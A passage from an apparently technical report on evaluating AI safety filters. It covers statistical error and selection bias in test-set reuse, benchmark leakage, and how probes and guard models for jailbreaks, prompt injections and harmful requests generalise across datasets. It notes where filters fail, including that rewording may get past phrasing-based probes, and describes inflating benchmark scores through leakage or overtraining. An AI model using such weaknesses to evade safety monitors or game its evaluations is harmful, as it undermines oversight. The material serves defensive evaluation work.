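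A low result in a single category may be due to chance. If true recall is 90% in each of ten categories, and each has 50 prompts, the lowest measured recall will typically be about 83%. The developer should test new examples from that category before concluding that the filter is weak there.

### Why a low false-positive rate needs more examples

A filter that wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages produces 10,000 false alarms per million harmless messages, so operators often want a rate of 0.1% or lower. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 harmless messages without a single false alarm. If false alarms do occur, the precision of the estimate depends mainly on how many the developer counts. At a rate of 1%, the 5,000 ordinary messages in the plan above would produce around 50 false alarms, enough to measure the rate to within about 0.3 percentage points.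 At a rate of 0.1%, they would produce only about 5, and the true rate could be between about 0.03% and 0.23%.

Distinguishing a rate of 0.1% from one of 0.2% takes about 23,500 harmless messages per filter, if each filter is tested on separate messages and the developer again wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Ordinary messages are easy to collect, but they also come in groups. A thousand messages from one company's automated system may contain only a few distinct texts.

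### Choosing the best of many settings

A confidence interval for one filter is not valid if the developer tries many filters and reports the best. Suppose a developer tests 50 settings on the same 100 harmful prompts, and every setting has a true recall of 80%. The standard error of each score is √(0.8 × 0.2/100), or 4 percentage points. The highest of 50 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so the best setting will show a recall of about 80 + 2.25 × 4 = 89%, although it is no better than the others.

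This is selection bias, and it grows slowly with the number of settings. With 1,000 settings, the multiplier is 3.24, which gives a best score of about 93%. Adding prompts reduces the bias more than testing fewer settings does. With 50 settings and 1,000 prompts, the best score would be about 83%.

In practice, different settings of one filter tend to miss the same prompts, so their scores are correlated. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ, the shared part of the error raises or lowers all the scores together and doesn't affect which one is highest. Only the rest of the error does, so the bias from picking the highest score is multiplied by √(1−ρ). With ρ = 0.75, the bias halves, and the best of the 50 settings would show about 84.5% instead of 89%.

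*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) measured this similarity among 66 image classifiers. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6. With that correlation, the best of the 50 filter settings would score about 86%, so the correlation removes roughly a third of the bias.

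In *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, Abdulkadir (2025) tuned safeguards for Mistral-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose language model, on very few prompts. The safeguards were four optional safety instructions and a harmfulness classifier with three modes, which together gave 48 settings. Abdulkadir tested each setting on 50 requests for malware, 50 jailbreak attempts and 50 harmless requests. Optuna, an optimisation program, then searched the same 48 settings in 24 trials, using only 10 prompts of each kind. Abdulkadir rescored the five best settings on the same sets of 50 used in the full comparison, and reports no result on fresh prompts.

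The paper's headline result for the classifier is that its "strict" mode reduced the success rate of malware requests from 48% to 38%, a difference of five prompts out of 50. Averaged over the combinations of instructions in the paper's results table, the rate was about 50% without the classifier and 47.5% in strict mode. Despite its name, "mild" mode should block more than strict mode, because it replaces answers that score at least 0.5 for harm, while strict mode replaces only those that score at least 0.8. But without any safety instructions, the success rate was 44% in mild mode and 38% in strict mode. The model wrote new answers for each test, so random variation is a likely explanation.

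The search on 10 prompts was even noisier. If all 24 trials had a true success rate of 47% and independent errors, there would be an 86% chance that at least one had a measured rate of 20% or lower. Abdulkadir acknowledges that the small samples lead to wide confidence intervals, and that using one classifier to both block answers and judge them biases the results. The search was about eight times faster than testing every setting, and it may be a good way to discard the worst ones. But the developer would need to test the chosen setting on prompts that weren't used to select it to know how well it works.

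### When each choice depends on earlier scores

In the example of 50 settings, the developer could have listed them all before seeing any scores. For such fixed choices there is a simple guarantee, which Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, use as their starting point. For k filters tested on n examples, the probability that any measured score is wrong by more than ε is at most

2k · exp(−2ε²n)

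For a single filter, Hoeffding's inequality limits this probability to 2 · exp(−2ε²n). The chance that at least one of k filters has a score off by more than ε can't exceed the sum of their separate chances, which gives the factor k. To be 95% sure that every score is within 5 points of the truth, a developer needs about 1,520 examples for 50 filters and about 2,440 for 5,000. The error grows only with √(log k / n), so making many fixed comparisons adds little error when the test set is large.

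However, developers rarely test a fixed list of filters. They see a score, change the filter and test again. The second filter then depends on the test examples through the first one's score, so Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies to the second filter's score on those examples. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, call this adaptive reuse and give tuning a model's settings as a prominent example.

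Blum and Hardt describe an attack that shows how much worse this can be. A contestant who knows nothing about the correct labels submits many random sets of yes-or-no answers, keeps those that score at least 50%, and then takes a majority vote among them on each test question. The kept sets agree with the correct labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages.

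On a test of 1,000 examples, the best of 1,000 random submissions will score about 55%. A majority vote among the submissions that scored above 50% will score about 71%, although it will still be right only half the time on new examples. With k submissions and n examples, the error from voting grows with √(k/n) instead of √(log k / n). Developers are unlikely to do this deliberately, but keeping and combining every small change that raises the score is a mild version of the same procedure. Reading the missed prompts and writing a rule for each inflates the score faster.

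One remedy is Thresholdout, a procedure proposed by Dwork and colleagues that limits what the developer learns about the held-out set. The developer submits a filter, and the procedure compares its scores on the training data and the held-out set. If the scores are close, the developer learns only that. If they differ, the developer receives a figure with random noise added. The noise comes from differential privacy, a set of techniques for giving answers that hardly depend on any single example. The number of questions the procedure can answer grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as the number of times the developer overfits grows no faster than the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018), which proposes a related method, identifies this quadratic limit as the main restriction.

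Dwork and colleagues also give a way to count what the developer has learned. If all earlier answers together fit into b bits, they can lead to at most 2ᵇ different next filters, so the probability of a misleading score is at most 2ᵇ times what it would be for a fixed choice. For a test of 1,000 harmful prompts, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees a 95% margin of 4.3 points before the developer receives any answers. After ten pass-or-fail answers, the margin for the next filter is 7.3 points. Ten exact scores can carry about 100 bits, which widens the margin to 19 points. These are worst-case guarantees, and the actual error will usually be much smaller. They still show why a developer who only needs to know whether a filter passed shouldn't ask for its exact score.

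Blum and Hardt designed a remedy called the Ladder for public competitions. It releases a new score only if the submission beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. This keeps contestants from using small random gains to guide their next submissions. In the worst case, the error of the best score grows roughly with (log k / n)^(1/3), which is far smaller than √(k/n) when there are many submissions. Another version has no preset margin and instead requires a gain of more than one standard error of the paired difference. In the earlier example of 300 prompts, that standard error is 1.3 points, so this version would report the three-point gain.

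A safety team could give the test set to a colleague who doesn't work on the filter and who reports only clear improvements. If several teams share the set and each receives separate feedback, they need more data. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of examples needed by the Ladder, a leaderboard method that also reports only clear improvements, grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts.

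Ordinary reuse can be much less damaging than the attack. Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle competition on predicting photo quality. The public ranking used 3,600 examples, and the final ranking used another 8,400. They found little overfitting, and the Ladder produced nearly the same rankings as Kaggle's usual method. They suggest that one reason reuse is sometimes harmless is that people who check only whether a new submission is well above their previous best are in effect already following the Ladder.

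### What fresh test sets found in other fields

Researchers have checked for this kind of damage by rebuilding old tests from new material. In the best-known case, Recht and colleagues rebuilt ImageNet. They also rebuilt CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark that developers had probably tuned against more heavily. Models were 3 to 15 points less accurate on the new CIFAR-10 images than on the originals. Their ranking barely changed, and the best model's accuracy fell the least, from 98.4% to 95.5%. Each extra point of accuracy on the old images corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new ones. As with ImageNet, they took this as evidence that reuse had not caused the fall.

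The re-analysis by Engstrom and colleagues weakens part of this argument for ImageNet. The original team matched old and new images by how often human labellers accepted each image's label, but used only about ten labellers per image, so some confusing images got a high rating by luck. The new images came from a pool with many more confusing ones, so more of these lucky ratings ended up in the new test set. When Engstrom and colleagues collected ratings from 40 labellers per image, the average acceptance rate was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new.

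After correction for this bias, each one-point gain on the old test corresponded to a gain of 1.01 points on the new one (±0.09), instead of 1.13. The newer models therefore no longer show a clear extra gain on the new images, but they show no clear loss either. Test reuse, other differences between the images, or both could account for the 3.6 points of the fall that remain unexplained. Filter developers can introduce the same bias if they match new prompts to old ones using two or three people's ratings of how obvious the harm is.

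*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems modelled on the popular benchmark GSM8k. People wrote the problems without help from language models, and the team matched the two sets on the number of steps and the size of the answers. The team then tested whether the sets were alike. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Under time pressure, another group solved slightly more of the new problems than the old ones. Two language models older than GSM8k did about equally well on both sets.

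Given these checks, a large fall in score is unlikely to be due to a difference in difficulty. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, and scores fell consistently across the Phi and Mistral families. Scores tended to fall further for models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8k, which suggests that some had partly memorised it. The leading models' scores hardly fell. Even Phi-2, which lost 6 points, solved more than half of the new problems, so overfitting inflated its score but doesn't explain most of it.

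GSM1k mainly reveals leakage, rather than the effect of choosing models by their test scores. However, Zhang and colleagues also found that several lesser-known models near the top of a public leaderboard did substantially worse on the new problems. Newer work suggests leakage remains a problem. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) cites evidence that models do worse on test material published after their training data ends. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* finds that giving no credit for leaked examples changes the ranking of some base models.

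*How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) distinguishes leakage from "biased overtraining", which means training too heavily on the tasks in the test. A filter's developer could do this by collecting large amounts of data on exactly the categories in a public benchmark. Removing near-copies of test prompts from the training data wouldn't help, because this can happen without any test prompt leaking.

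These studies suggest that in image recognition, a change in the examples mattered more than reuse, while leakage was a substantial factor for some language models. Neither result carries over directly to safety filters. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 images, and Mania and colleagues calculate that, with 95% probability, 257,397 models fixed in advance could all score within one point of their true accuracy. On a test of 500 harmful prompts, a single filter's measured recall can easily be off by more than that. Picking the best of 50 equally good and independent models would inflate measured accuracy by less than half a point on ImageNet, compared with 9 points of recall for the 50 filter settings tested on 100 prompts.

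Filters also usually choose between only two labels, and Mania and colleagues cite evidence that having many classes reduces overfitting from reuse. Reuse is therefore likely to matter more for a small filter test than it did for ImageNet, although versions of the same filter may be more alike than the image models were, which would reduce the bias. In the automated search for Gemini's probes, gains on validation data only partly carried over to the test. This is consistent with overfitting from reuse, but the test data also differed in kind. If a test has several thousand varied prompts and the developer uses it only a few times, reuse should cause little bias, and a large drop in performance on new harms would more likely come from the harms themselves.

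### Retiring and rotating a test set

A developer who expects to test many versions can randomly divide the examples into batches at the start and withhold each batch until it is needed. Smaller batches give less precise estimates. With 1,500 independent examples and a recall of 90%, the margin of error is 1.5 points for the whole set and 2.6 points for each of three equal batches. However, the developer can then measure strict overfitting as a clear fall in recall from an old batch to a new one.

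The developer should decide in advance when to open the next batch, and keep a record of every test and what it revealed. These rules cover the common cases:

| What happens | What to do |
|---|---|
| Someone uses the filter's misses to change the filter | Move that batch into the development data |
| The number of comparisons reaches the agreed limit | Open the next batch |
| The filter scores clearly lower on a new batch than on the old one | Stop reporting the old score |
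| Prompts from a batch become public | Retire the whole batch |
| Every serious candidate catches nearly everything | Keep the batch to detect regressions and collect harder examples |
| The policy changes | Label the texts again before comparing scores |

The developer can use the selection-bias formula to set a rough limit on the number of comparisons. With 1,000 independent harmful prompts, a recall of 90% and a correlation of 0.6 between versions, choosing the best of ten equally good versions inflates the chosen version's score by about 0.9 percentage points. If the developer cares about differences of 2 points, ten comparisons are probably acceptable. The limit should be lower if the developer uses each score to design the next version, or if the prompts fall into a few similar groups.

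Zhang and colleagues set such conditions for GSM1k. They kept the problems private and committed to publishing them in June 2025, or earlier if three open-source models with different origins reached 95%. Because they could reach some companies' models only over the internet, they had to send the problems to those companies. They held back a small reserve of problems that had passed the same quality checks, in case the others leaked. A developer who tests a filter hosted by another company also risks leaking the test examples.

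Another approach is to publish new editions of the test regularly. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* reports results on editions of its benchmark labelled 2025a and 2026a. A new edition may be harder or easier than the old one. To allow for this, the developer can run the same frozen filter on both. If that filter scores 92% on the old edition and 88% on the new one, a later version that scores 90% on the new edition may well be an improvement. Some of the four-point drop could come from overfitting to the old edition, so it helps to run a second filter that nobody tuned on either edition.

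Rotation is harder when the test is meant to cover new categories. Suppose a filter does badly on self-harm in the first batch, and the developer adds self-harm examples to the training data. The unseen self-harm prompts in the remaining batches now test only new examples in a known category. To test another new category later, the developer has to keep whole categories in reserve and avoid looking at the filter's results on them.

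## What happens when whole datasets are held out?

Several years before the first guard models, hate speech researchers found that a classifier trained on one collection of abusive posts did well on more posts from that collection but much worse on posts that another team had gathered. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, attributed this gap to biased datasets. For example, if a team finds abuse by searching for arguments about one sport, a classifier can learn that any mention of the sport signals abuse. Later papers on the problem include *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse* (2020) and *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021), a review of obstacles and solutions.

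### Leave-one-dataset-out

A developer who already has several datasets can check for overfitting without collecting new data by training the filter on all but one dataset, testing it on the one left out, and repeating this for each dataset. The more common method is five-fold cross-validation, which pools all the data, splits it at random into five parts, and tests on each part after training on the other four. Examples from every dataset then appear in both the training and test data, so learning patterns specific to one dataset helps the filter score well.

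Fomin compared the two methods on the 18 datasets described earlier. They contain about 105,000 prompts, of which 47% are malicious, meaning harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections or attempts to extract hidden information. Fomin merged two datasets that use the same set-up, which left 17 rounds of training and testing. The filter was a simple probe on the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B.

| Test | AUC |
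|---|---|
| Five-fold cross-validation | 0.996 |
| Ordinary test split from the same datasets | 0.997 |
| Leave-one-dataset-out | 0.912 |

Under cross-validation, a random malicious prompt scored no higher than a random harmless one in 0.4% of pairs. When whole datasets were held out, this happened in 8.8% of pairs, 22 times as often. The ordinary test split didn't show this increase. The drop in performance comes with the change of dataset, and almost none of it is strict overfitting, because cross-validation also tests each probe on prompts it didn't train on.

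Fomin repeated the comparison on three more models. The gap was 8.0 points for Gemma-3-27B, 15.4 for Qwen-3.5-4B and 16.5 for Qwen-3.5-2B. (The two scores reported for the last model, 0.998 and 0.829, actually differ by 16.9.)

Six of the datasets have official test splits, which allows a comparison of accuracy for each one:

| Dataset | Share malicious | Accuracy on its test split | Accuracy when held out | Gap in points |
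|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

Mosscap contains only attempts to extract a password, Enron contains only ordinary company emails, and the other four datasets mix attacks with harmless prompts. The two accuracy columns come from different samples of each dataset, and Deepset's test split has only 116 prompts, so the small gap between its two accuracies could easily be due to chance.

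The probe caught only 42.8% of HarmBench when that dataset was held out, compared with 90.8% of AdvBench. Llama Guard caught 97.4% of the prompts in the two datasets combined while wrongly flagging 3.0% of harmless prompts, so the HarmBench prompts aren't hard for every filter. With its threshold set to give the same false-positive rate, the probe caught 63.9% of the combined prompts. Meta may have trained Llama Guard on similar requests, so this comparison doesn't show that Llama Guard transfers better in general. The probe did better on indirect prompt injections, catching 60.4% compared with Llama Guard's 27.4%.

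The probe's recall also depended heavily on which model it used and which token's activations it read. On InjecAgent, a set of malicious instructions hidden in the output of an agent's tools, the probe caught 98.9% with Llama-3.1-8B and none with Qwen-3.5-2B. Reading the Llama activations four tokens later raised recall on HarmBench from 43% to 65%, but lowered it from 71% to 29% on LLMail, a set of emails containing injections. A developer could not have predicted these differences from the cross-validation scores alone.

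Because the datasets differ so much, 17 is a small sample. Fomin reports a 95% interval of 0.911 to 0.915 for the AUC of 0.912, treating every prompt as independent. That interval describes the uncertainty for these datasets but gives little indication of how the probe would perform on a new one. Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts, and the probe's recall on them averaged 73%, with a standard deviation of 21 points. Treating each dataset as one data point, as the previous section did with categories, gives that average a margin of error of 22 points.

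### Related datasets and duplicates

Holding out one dataset is a weak test if a close relative stays in the training data. When Fomin held out HarmBench, AdvBench was still there, and the two are close together in the model's activations. An appendix therefore reports what happened when Fomin held out whole categories of dataset at once:

| Category | One dataset held out | Whole category held out |
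|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Indirect injections | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Harmless prompts | 94.2% | 90.5% |

Accuracy on harmful requests fell by another 26.5 points, while the other categories changed little. On LLMail, accuracy rose by 9.9 points when the other injection datasets were also held out, so training on a related dataset can also lower a probe's accuracy. A developer should first look for groups of similar datasets, then hold out each group together as well as each dataset alone.

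Fomin also searched for duplicates between datasets. About 10.5% of the benchmark had an exact copy in another dataset, and all of these were harmless prompts shared between harmless datasets. Fomin concludes that removing them would, if anything, widen the gap. This seems right, because a copy of a held-out prompt can remain in the training data and make the test easier. For the same reason, leave-one-dataset-out doesn't eliminate leakage by itself, although the appendix suggests that it does.

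### Do dataset shortcuts cause the gap?

The natural explanation is that the probe learned to recognise datasets instead of attacks. To look for such shortcuts, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, which converts a model's activations into a long list of more interpretable features, only a few of them active at once. Fomin trained a probe on these features and recorded each feature's weight, then retrained it with each dataset removed in turn and divided the new weights by the old. A feature counted as a shortcut if this ratio was one half or less for at least one dataset.

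By this measure, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features were shortcuts. The count depends on the cut-off ratio, with 0.3 giving 7 and 0.7 giving 28. The measure can also misclassify useful features as shortcuts. If only one dataset contains password extraction, a feature that detects it will lose weight when that dataset is held out, even though the feature responds to a real attack.

Removing all 14 features hardly changed the AUC, so Fomin doesn't claim that they cause the gap. Fomin puts more weight on a second experiment, which removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identify a prompt's dataset before training the probe. Accuracy under leave-one-dataset-out fell by 1.75 points, compared with 0.02 when Fomin removed 16 random directions. Accuracy on single datasets changed much more, rising by 21.4 points on LLMail and falling by 34.4 on InjecAgent.

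Fomin reads this as a sign that information about the dataset and information about safety partly overlap in the model. But they would overlap even for an ideal probe. Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so knowing whether a prompt is malicious already narrows down which dataset it came from. The experiment shows that the two are hard to separate in this collection, but it isn't evidence that the probe relied on information about the dataset.

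Fomin then tried seven standard remedies:

| Remedy | Change in points |
|---|---|
| Penalise the probe's features for revealing the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions that identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Give prompts from large datasets less weight | −1.0 |
| The same, with a milder adjustment | −0.5 |
| Give each category of attack equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balance malicious and harmless prompts | 0.0 to −0.1 |
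| Remove shortcut features (on Gemma-3-27B) | +0.7 |

None of the seven remedies came close to closing the gap. Their effects appear to be reported as changes in accuracy, while the 8.4-point gap is in AUC, but accuracy under leave-one-dataset-out was only 81.8%, so the changes are small on that scale too. Fomin didn't tune the remedies exhaustively, and all seven use the same prompts. The paper doesn't test adding harmless prompts written in the style of each malicious dataset, which would address the shortcut more directly.

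### Does the scoring exaggerate the gap?

The AUC of 0.912 pools scores from 17 separately trained probes, which can lower the AUC even if each probe ranks its held-out dataset well. Suppose one probe gives a malicious prompt 0.9 and a harmless one 0.6, while another gives a malicious prompt 0.4 and a harmless one 0.1. Each probe has an AUC of 1 on its held-out dataset. Pooling the scores puts the second malicious prompt below the first harmless one, so the AUC drops to 0.75. Cross-validation also pools scores from several probes, but they train on nearly the same data, so their scores are on similar scales.

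The results show signs of this. The best threshold for a single dataset ranged from 0.01 to 0.73. For the probe on sparse features, the average AUC within the mixed datasets was 0.867, and the pooled AUC was 0.838. The two figures come from slightly different settings and different sets of data, so the 3-point difference is only a rough guide to how much pooling lowers AUC.

Pooling can't explain the whole gap, however. The Jayavibhav dataset is half malicious, and a single probe scored all of it. Accuracy was still 25 points lower than on the ordinary test split, and moving the threshold from 0.5 to the best value would have improved F1 by less than a point. Different labelling rules could account for some of the drop. Across the five datasets with a reasonable mix of both classes, the gap in accuracy averaged 12.5 points, so it isn't confined to datasets with one class.

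Datasets with only one class do distort the test in another way. When Fomin held out Enron's harmless emails, most of the remaining emails came from LLMail and BIPIA, where nearly every example contains an injection. A probe trained on these could easily learn to treat emails as malicious, and it wrongly flagged 17.4% of the Enron emails. A filter trained on all the datasets would have seen harmless emails too. But Fomin points out that several harmless datasets are so easy that they pull the average gap towards zero.

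The loss on new datasets is therefore real, but 8.4 points is only a rough estimate. Recall and the false-positive rate for each dataset are more useful than the pooled AUC. Fomin works at Zenity, a security vendor that may benefit from the claim that standard tests overstate how well existing filters work. But the result also reflects poorly on Fomin's own probes, and the code is public, so others can repeat the test.

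### Probes trained on only two datasets

Less varied training data led to a much larger fall in *False Sense of Security*. Wang and colleagues trained each probe on one harmful and one harmless dataset, with at most 500 prompts from each. The harmless one was Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, and the harmful one was either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. They tested the probes on seven language models, with these results:

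| Harmful training data | Accuracy on new examples from the same datasets | Recall on HarmBench | Recall on AdvBench | Harmless Dolly prompts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99–100% | 11–31% | 12–43% | 12–21% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 99% | 0–8% | 0–15% | 5–11% |

A probe with no information about harm would flag harmful and harmless prompts equally often, and some of these probes did worse than that. The probe for Llama-3.1-70B and ForbiddenQuestions flagged 5.4% of the harmless Dolly prompts but only 0.4% of the harmful AdvBench prompts. It had apparently learned a cue that points the wrong way on AdvBench. The cue may be the form of the prompts, since ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca and AdvBench contain many commands.

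Fomin's probe on Llama-3.1-8B, trained on 16 datasets, caught 43% of HarmBench and 91% of AdvBench. The best of Wang and colleagues' probes on the same model caught 29% of HarmBench and 42% of AdvBench. The two studies used different classifiers and settings, but the comparison suggests that variety in the training data helps.

In the first of three follow-up tests of what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues replaced the probe with a naive Bayes classifier that only counts words and short phrases. On new examples from the training datasets, it was usually more than 95% accurate and never below 84%, so vocabulary alone is nearly enough to pass the usual test. This doesn't prove that the probes used vocabulary. A comparison on HarmBench or AdvBench as held-out datasets would have been more revealing, but the team reports no naive Bayes results for that setting.

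The second and third tests, the harmless rewrites and their rephrased versions described at the start of this report, showed how much the probes relied on phrasing. The type of classifier made little difference. On Gemma-3-4B, logistic regression and a small neural network also classified only about 23–30% of the harmless rewrites correctly. The probes wrongly flagged 40–80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as "How do I kill a Python process?"

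These tests give better evidence of a shortcut than Fomin's analysis of features, because they change content and phrasing separately. But the team rephrased only the harmless rewrites. Rephrasing the original harmful requests would have shown whether a user can get past the probe by rewording alone. Each probe was also trained on only two sources, so a probe trained on many might not rely on phrasing as much.

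### Asking the model to classify the prompt first

Wang and colleagues' language models could recognise harmful prompts when asked directly, so they contained information that the probes missed. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) tried to make that information easier for a probe to read. They added a short instruction after the user's prompt, telling the model to classify the input as malicious or benign, and applied the probe at the end of that instruction. The system then discards the instruction, so the answer the user receives doesn't change.

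They tested this with leave-one-dataset-out on 13 datasets, nine of which contain malicious prompts. Averaged over those nine, the results were:

| Model | AUC without the instruction | AUC with it | Recall at 1% false positives without it | Recall with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.897 | 0.936 | 31% | 51% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.917 | 0.949 | 18% | 42% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.942 | 0.947 | 30% | 35% |

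AUC improved in 22 of the 27 combinations of model and dataset. To find out why, David and Fomin tried other instructions of similar length. On Llama, an irrelevant fact about the ocean made no difference. But asking the model to sort the input into classes called "A" and "B", without explaining either, raised AUC almost as much as naming the real classes. On Gemma, even the irrelevant fact helped somewhat.

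David and Fomin conclude that the request to classify matters more than what the classes mean. This holds for AUC on Llama and Gemma. But an operator has to set a threshold, and at a false-positive rate of 1% the meaningless labels lowered Llama's average recall by 8 points, while the real ones raised it by 20. The meaningless labels' success on AUC also shows that the improvement there doesn't depend on attack words in the instruction. The probe may still rely on trigger words or phrasing in the prompt, and David and Fomin don't claim that it detects harmfulness itself.

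The instruction restores only part of the lost performance. If the Llama probe would score 0.996 on familiar datasets, as in Fomin's earlier study, the instruction recovers about two fifths of the gap. This estimate is loose because the datasets and scoring differ, and David and Fomin warn that their absolute scores are less reliable than the differences between instructions. Even with the instruction, the Llama and Gemma probes missed about half or more of the malicious prompts at the strict threshold. Gemma's recall rose from 17% to 62% on HarmBench, but only from 2% to 4% on Mosscap. Qwen's recall on Mosscap fell from 15% to below 1%.

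A better probe can improve detection by a similar amount without any instruction. A probe that combined information from every token of the prompt, instead of using only one, had an AUC of 0.934 on Llama. Adding the instruction raised that to 0.952. The benchmark leaves out the three datasets of indirect injections from Fomin's study, so these results apply to chat prompts. They also aren't an independent check of the earlier work, since Fomin is one of the two authors and both work at Zenity.

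### Guard models outside their training source

Retraining a probe 17 times takes little computing power, but retraining a large guard model that often could take a great deal. It takes less to train once on a single source and compare the model's score on that source's test set with its scores on test sets from other sources. In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) trained a small guard model on WildGuardTrain, a public dataset, with some extra labels from GPT-4.1. Its F1 was 87.5 on the matching test set, WildGuardTest, and averaged 87.7 on four other sets of prompts.

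At first sight, then, there is no generalisation gap at all. But the test sets differ in difficulty, so it helps to look at the six larger guard models that the team ran on the same prompts:

| Test set | GLiGuard's F1 | Median F1 of the six others | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest (same source) | 87.5 | 84.9 | +3 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 85.2 | 83.4 | +2 |
| HarmBench | 99.0 | 98.0 | +1 |
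| SimpleSafetyTests | 97.7 | 99.0 | −1 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 69.0 | 73.8 | −5 |

Relative to the other models, GLiGuard does best on the test set from the same source as its training data. The advantage is small except when compared with OpenAI Moderation. WildGuard-7B, from the team that made the training data, shows a similar pattern, scoring 88.9 on WildGuardTest and 72.1 on OpenAI Moderation. Some of that shortfall may come from different rules about what counts as harmful. Zaratiana and colleagues looked through harmful examples from OpenAI Moderation that GLiGuard had missed, and all of them were personal accounts of injury or self-harm, which another policy might well permit.

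The high score on HarmBench contrasts sharply with the 43% recall of Fomin's probe. It shows that a filter can do well on HarmBench without training on it, although the paper reports no search for near-copies of HarmBench prompts in WildGuardTrain. HarmBench also contains only harmful prompts, so false alarms don't affect the score.

The four other sets weren't entirely held out either. GLiGuard makes several predictions about each prompt, and the team chose the rule for combining them based on average F1 across these five test sets. Compared with using the main prediction alone, the chosen rule raised F1 from 95.8 to 99.0 on HarmBench and lowered it from 73.0 to 69.0 on OpenAI Moderation. The average rose by only 0.7 points, so the selection bias is probably small.

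### From chat to agents

The guard models in that comparison all read chat messages. AI agents produce logs of tool calls, results and intermediate steps, and the same harm can appear in either kind of text. *UniGuard* measures how well guard models carry over from chat to agents, using a set of these logs called ATBench. Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 7.3 on ATBench, and two sizes of Qwen3Guard scored 9.8 and 8.3. The smaller Qwen3Guard scored 85.2 on the prompts in WildGuardTest, so its training on chat helped very little on the agent logs.

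The team then took 1,000 safety cases from public chat datasets and had a language model rewrite them as longer conversations, agent logs and logs of several agents working together. They trained the smaller Qwen3Guard on all the versions, with one extra objective that rewards the model for representing versions of the same case similarly and another that adjusts its confidence. Its F1 on ATBench rose from 9.8 to 66.4. Ordinary training on the same data, without either objective, raised it to 46.7, so about two thirds of the improvement came from training on the new formats.

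Retraining had already exposed the model to agent logs, so ATBench tested whether it could handle logs from a different source with a different layout. F1 alone doesn't show how useful the result is. For instance, if half of the logs were unsafe, a filter that flagged every log would get an F1 of 66.7.

Training on agent logs barely reduced performance on chat, with F1 falling by an average of 0.35 points across eight comparisons on prompts and answers. Most of these comparisons used WildGuard, Aegis 2.0, BeaverTails or ToxicChat, which also supplied the 1,000 cases, so they show that the model kept its old skills on familiar sources. The developers don't claim that it will recognise new areas of harm or work with unfamiliar tools. They caution that synthetic logs may be simpler than those of real agents, and plan to add logs from deployed systems.

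## Does a filter carry over to harm categories and policies it was not trained on?

The datasets in the previous section came from different teams, but most of them use roughly the same definition of harm. A new category or policy changes that definition, and it isn't obvious that a filter should still work under the new one.

### What should a filter carry over to?

A filter built for a fixed list of harms doesn't have to flag harms outside that list. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim et al., 2026) tested eleven existing filters on requests from finance, medicine and law. Perspective, which scores how toxic a comment is, had an F1 of 0.003. One of the harmful requests was for ways to obscure high "haircuts" (reductions in an asset's assumed value to allow for risk) in asset evaluations. It contains no insult or threat, so a toxicity filter that lets it through is working as intended. The low score shows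 that Perspective is unsuitable for a bank, but it isn't evidence of overfitting.

Generalisation matters more when a filter takes a written policy as input, because a filter that misses something the policy plainly forbids has failed at its main task. OpenAI released two such models in October 2025, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and a smaller 20b version. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* says they are designed to follow explicit policies that the operator provides. The model card, *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, claims that the model generalises because it interprets the policy.

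People disagree about whether developers should aim for that kind of filter. Supporters argue that rules vary and change too quickly for retraining. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of a video platform that wants a policy on youth safety and a gaming forum that wants to classify posts about cheating. Neither is likely to have thousands of labelled examples, but both can write down their rules.

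The case for a narrow filter, retrained for each harm, is that it can be more accurate and cheaper to run. OpenAI concedes in *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform its models, which reason from a policy, and that this reasoning takes a lot of time and computing power. Retraining also costs less when a language model writes the examples from the policy, as in *Constitutional Classifiers*.

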